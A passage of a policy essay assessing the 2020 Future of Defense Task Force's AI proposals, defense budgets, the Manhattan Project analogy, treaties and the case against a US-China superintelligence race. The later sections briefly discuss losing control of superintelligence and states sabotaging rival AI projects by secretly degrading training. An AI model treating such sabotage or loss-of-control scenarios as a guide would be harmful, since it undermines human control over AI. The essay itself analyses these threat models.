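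Congress was responsible for much of the increase in 2026. The Department of Defense had requested about $18 billion for science and technology in its regular budget, according to its *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025), and lawmakers approved $21.6 billion. A separate budget law passed in 2025 added $6.2 billion.

The share would fall in 2027 because the department wants to increase its total budget by 44 percent, to $1.45 trillion, while spending less on science and technology. Meeting the Task Force's target would take about $49 billion. Early research would lose the most. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) shows that the request would cut basic research by $207 million and applied research by $1.07 billion compared with the regular 2026 budget.

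If the GDP target refers to basic research, the federal government is no closer to meeting it. It still spends well under a quarter of one percent of GDP on basic research. For 2027, the administration requested less than $4 billion for the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research at universities. The foundation had more than $8 billion in 2020.

The Defense Innovation Unit has done much better. The department requested $956 million for it for fiscal 2027, almost 33 times the 2020 figure and far more than the tenfold increase Shah proposed. The 2020 and 2027 figures may not cover exactly the same activities.

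The Department of War requested even more for AI and autonomy, with $58.5 billion for AI and joint command networks and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Most of the second sum appears to go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and evaluates such systems. The group would receive $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

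Relatively little of this money is for inventing new AI. The department wants $46 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", mainly large-scale computing infrastructure, and $6.8 billion to put existing AI into weapons and office systems. It requested $2.2 billion for leading-edge AI research and development. That is about a quarter of what the AI commission had wanted by 2025, although the commission may have counted more kinds of work.

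About three-quarters of the combined request for AI and autonomy also lies outside the regular defense budget and depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calls this a bet. If Congress does not pass such a law, the department loses all $46 billion for the AI arsenal and $39.2 billion for drones.

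## Will AI decide the competition with China, and does the Manhattan Project fit?

The Task Force put AI first because its members believed that it could settle the competition between the United States and China. They never set out the argument in one place, but it runs as follows:

1. AI will change how wars are won.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain an advantage that its rivals may never overcome.
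3. China aims to lead by 2030 and can direct private companies to help.
4. The United States therefore needs a national effort that joins government and industry.

### The evidence for each step

The task force members expected machines to surpass people in speed, in analyzing large data sets and in recognizing patterns. They thought future wars would open with remote and autonomous systems attacking satellites and computer networks. They relied mainly on the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to support AI's importance. They quoted its prediction that the country with the most resilient and productive economy will be best placed to lead the world, and that this economy will depend on AI. That prediction is about broad economic strength and includes little about how an army would win a battle.

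The Future of Defense Task Force wrote that the winner of the AI race would hold "a critical, and perhaps insurmountable, military and economic advantage", but cited no source for this claim. Elsewhere it predicted that superiority in new technology would bring an advantage lasting decades, possibly into the next century. It did not explain why rivals could not catch up.

The task force documented China's intentions better. For the 2030 goal, it cited a New York Times article about a plan the Chinese government published in 2017. For military-civil fusion, China's policy of turning commercial advances into military equipment, it cited an article by Elsa Kania, who had briefed the task force. It also drew on a Ronald Reagan Institute report to argue that China's long-term, top-down plan lets the country seize innovation wherever it occurs.

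A plan and a policy show what a government wants, but not whether it will succeed. The members also claimed a "consensus" among experts that China could overtake the United States militarily in as few as five years, but their footnote cites only one magazine article. They were inconsistent about central direction, treating it as a Chinese strength but concluding that the United States would do best by relying on its open economy.

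The task force also had a political reason for wanting the United States to lead in AI. According to Medill National Security Zone, Moulton warned that without the report's plan the world order would shift toward authoritarianism. The members worried about China's exports of surveillance technology, although they noted that more than a third of all countries, including many Western-style democracies, already used some form of AI surveillance. This concern about who sets the rules applies even if AI doesn't decide a war.

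### Would a lead last?

The report contains several reasons to doubt that AI will decide the competition with China. The task force members found that the United States had left the Cold War with a large military and economic lead and had since lost much of it. They expected hostile states and non-state groups to acquire new technology because private companies were developing so much of it. They also cited a former head of the National Security Agency, who estimated in 2012 that industrial espionage was costing the country $250 billion a year.

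The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a permanent lead. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what would have to be true for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give one country a decisive military advantage. Its arrival would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it became decisive. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at anyone's mercy. The Task Force discussed neither condition. Most of the military uses of AI it listed, such as logistics and intelligence analysis, sound like gradual improvements.

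An AI safety researcher, a former chairman of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI later made a better case for a lasting lead, one that the Task Force did not make. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), argues that superintelligence would speed up every later military invention and might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that guarantee nuclear retaliation. If AI speeds up research on AI itself, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking. That possibility deserves more weight now than in 2020, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading American laboratories.

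Using AI well may matter at least as much as inventing it. Britain built the first tanks, but Germany made better use of tanks in 1940. Katzke and Futerman think a country that didn't lead in developing human-level AI might still gain an advantage by spreading it through its economy. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect successful adoption to be "a determining factor in national strength". The Task Force made a similar point in its workforce chapter, writing that technological superiority does not guarantee victory.

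If adoption matters most, a country with slightly worse models could still gain the advantage by using them sooner. This supports the Task Force's purchasing rules, which are meant to promote deployment, but weakens the claim that the winner of a race takes everything.

### The original Manhattan Project

The wartime project ran from 1942 to 1945 under General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers. The Army in effect built cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in less than two years, according to CSIS. Oak Ridge enriched uranium, Hanford made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos designed the bombs. Major John Lansdale, an Army counterintelligence officer, oversaw a network that watched the sites and cleared the workers. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants, but the government paid for everything and was the only customer.

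Eric Lofgren's estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money adjusts only for prices, which makes the cost look modest. Its share of American GDP is a better measure of the national effort. Hendrycks and colleagues put that share at 0.4 percent, which would be roughly $125 billion a year today.

| Feature | Manhattan Project | American AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An atomic bomb | Many systems with many uses |
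| Sign of success | A nuclear explosion | No agreed test |
| Direction | One general | Competing companies and many agencies |
| Money | Federal government | Mostly private investors and customers |
| Secrecy | Hidden sites and compartmented work | Trade secrets, alongside published research and models on public sale |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and electricity |
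| Users | The military | Businesses, the public and government |

The projects are most alike in their need for huge plants and large amounts of power. The Department of Energy regards Oak Ridge as a promising site for AI data centers. But Army general Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, who wrote the CSIS article in favor of a second Manhattan Project, concede that AI relies on known mathematics and model designs. They think progress depends on refining those designs and getting enough chips, which takes a large network of firms more than secluded groups of scientists.

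Two other mismatches come from the Task Force's own report. In Recommendation VIII, the members wrote that the private sector, not the government, now leads in research and development, and they quoted Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, making the same point. In 1942 no company was making atomic bombs, so the government had to create the industry. An American AI project would have to work with companies that already lead the field and have other customers, and whose staff may object. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, in 2018 after some employees raised ethical concerns. The members thought, however, that frustration with Pentagon procedures deterred more companies than ethical concerns did.

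The members also blamed slow adoption for the Pentagon's weakness in AI. The wartime scientists, by contrast, did not know whether a bomb would work, but once it did, the military used it within a month. A project on the same model might produce better AI and still leave the Pentagon slow to adopt it.

Defenders of the phrase can reply that it means urgency and priority, not a secret state laboratory. That is fair, since the members repeatedly asked for a "whole-of-nation" approach. But giving AI priority means making other programs wait. The wartime project could claim scarce materials and labor ahead of other programs, while none of the measures under Recommendation I gives AI priority for money, chips or people.

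Urgency can also outlast the reason for it. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany turned out to be far behind.

### A global treaty on AI

In Recommendation II the Task Force asked the United States to lead the writing and ratification of a global treaty on civilian and military AI. It named three models:

- The Geneva Conventions protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war.
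- The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and provides for inspections.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons, and commits them all to pursue disarmament.

These agreements work very differently, and the members did not say which features they wanted to copy. They asked for accountability, transparency, fairness, limits on harmful use and an international code of ethics that protects privacy. Countries would be able to amend the treaty as technology changed.

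Democracies would lead the drafting, but the goal was for every country to sign, especially those developing AI. China would therefore have had to accept privacy rules written by its rivals. The members took no side on the most contested military question, whether to ban autonomous weapons. They noted that about 25 countries wanted a ban and that the United States did not.

A country can race to develop AI and lead a treaty on it at the same time if the treaty governs how countries use AI. The Geneva Conventions have never stopped anyone from building better weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during their arms race while keeping their own arsenals. But a government can't credibly propose a ban on building certain kinds of AI while trying to build them first. Most of what the Task Force wanted concerns use, so its first two recommendations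 don't contradict each other outright. Still, a government that announces a race for an insurmountable lead gives its rival good reason to distrust any treaty it offers.

In their 2022 review, the co-chairs of the Future of Defense Task Force graded progress on the treaty as "Starting Implementation". They cited the Pentagon's ethical guidelines for AI, the European Union's AI regulation and a resolution on AI ethics that 193 countries had adopted at UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency.

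The co-chairs' account was generous. The guidelines applied only to the Pentagon. The co-chairs described the European regulation as binding, but in March 2022 it was still a proposal. The UNESCO resolution was not binding, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. The co-chairs named no treaty negotiation that the United States was leading. In 2024 the United States signed a binding AI convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, but that convention excludes national defense.

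### Later calls for a Manhattan Project

The next prominent call came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

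The commissioners came much closer to the wartime model than the Task Force had. They named a product and asked Congress for multiyear contracting powers and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill defense orders first. Recommendation I included no comparable priority. But the commissioners named no sum or director in their recommendation, and like the Task Force, they expected private companies to do much of the work.

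President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Administration officials also compared its scale to the Apollo program, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

The Genesis Mission is meant to use AI for science. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data, train AI models on them and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order put the energy secretary in charge of carrying this out and gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. The department was to seek a first demonstration on one of them within 270 days, by August 2026.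 The mission has a leader and deadlines, which the Task Force's proposal lacked, but it has many goals and the order itself provides no money.

In the CSIS article, Kwon and Jensen propose a supporting role for the Army. Reserve and National Guard units could help build data centers and power plants, while teams of intelligence and cyber specialists would help companies protect them. The Army would also train workers and visibly adopt AI in its operations. Kwon was a director of operations at Army headquarters, so the article is partly a case for Kwon's own service.

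The 2020 report seems to have had little direct influence on these proposals. The executive order, the CSIS article, and the commission's recommendation do not mention it. Kwon and Jensen trace the recent calls to the commission. The Manhattan Project is a familiar comparison, and people could easily have made it independently.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would put every other country at the winner's mercy, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. A race would leave less time to make the system controllable, and losing control of something stronger than any army would be catastrophic. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few officials or executives enormous power at home, which might end the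 democracy the race was supposed to protect.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because rivals keep pace if their spies can steal the work and have more reason to attack if they can't. Tight security also requires extreme centralization, which would make the project easier to destroy in a single strike.

A government might still race out of fear. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build their own.

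This changes if each side can be confident that the other will hold back. In an illustrative game, each country gets 10 points if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country does worse by racing against a restrained rival, so it has reason to race only if it doesn't trust the rival to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

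The argument relies on verification to build that trust, on the grounds that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument today, because the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to the public and use similar chips and data centers for both.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

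Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a bid for dominance, but they rely on threats more than trust. If a country detects a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, they expect it to sabotage that attempt, perhaps first by secretly degrading a model's training and in the extreme by bombing data centers. Knowing this, neither side would try to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about escalation, data centers far from cities and enough transparency for rivals to see what happens inside them.

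Better security may make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* points out that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

These objections apply more to the Task Force's language than to its measures. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of keeping a general technological advantage over China, and they think the country can pursue that aim without the race. Requiring a weapons program to consider an AI alternative fits the older aim, but promising to win a race for a perhaps insurmountable advantage goes beyond it.

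### The competition in late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind. China could well close that gap.

It also depends heavily on chips. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That month, The Business Times reported that if the Chinese laboratory Moonshot lost all access to such data centers, it expected to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before.

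Private companies now spend on a scale that the Task Force never proposed for the government. In a November 2026 securities filing reported by Fortune, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That one company's commitments equal about seven years of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way.

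The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on AI. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements. The Task Force had wanted democracies to write the rules and China to sign them, but these talks began between the United States and China.
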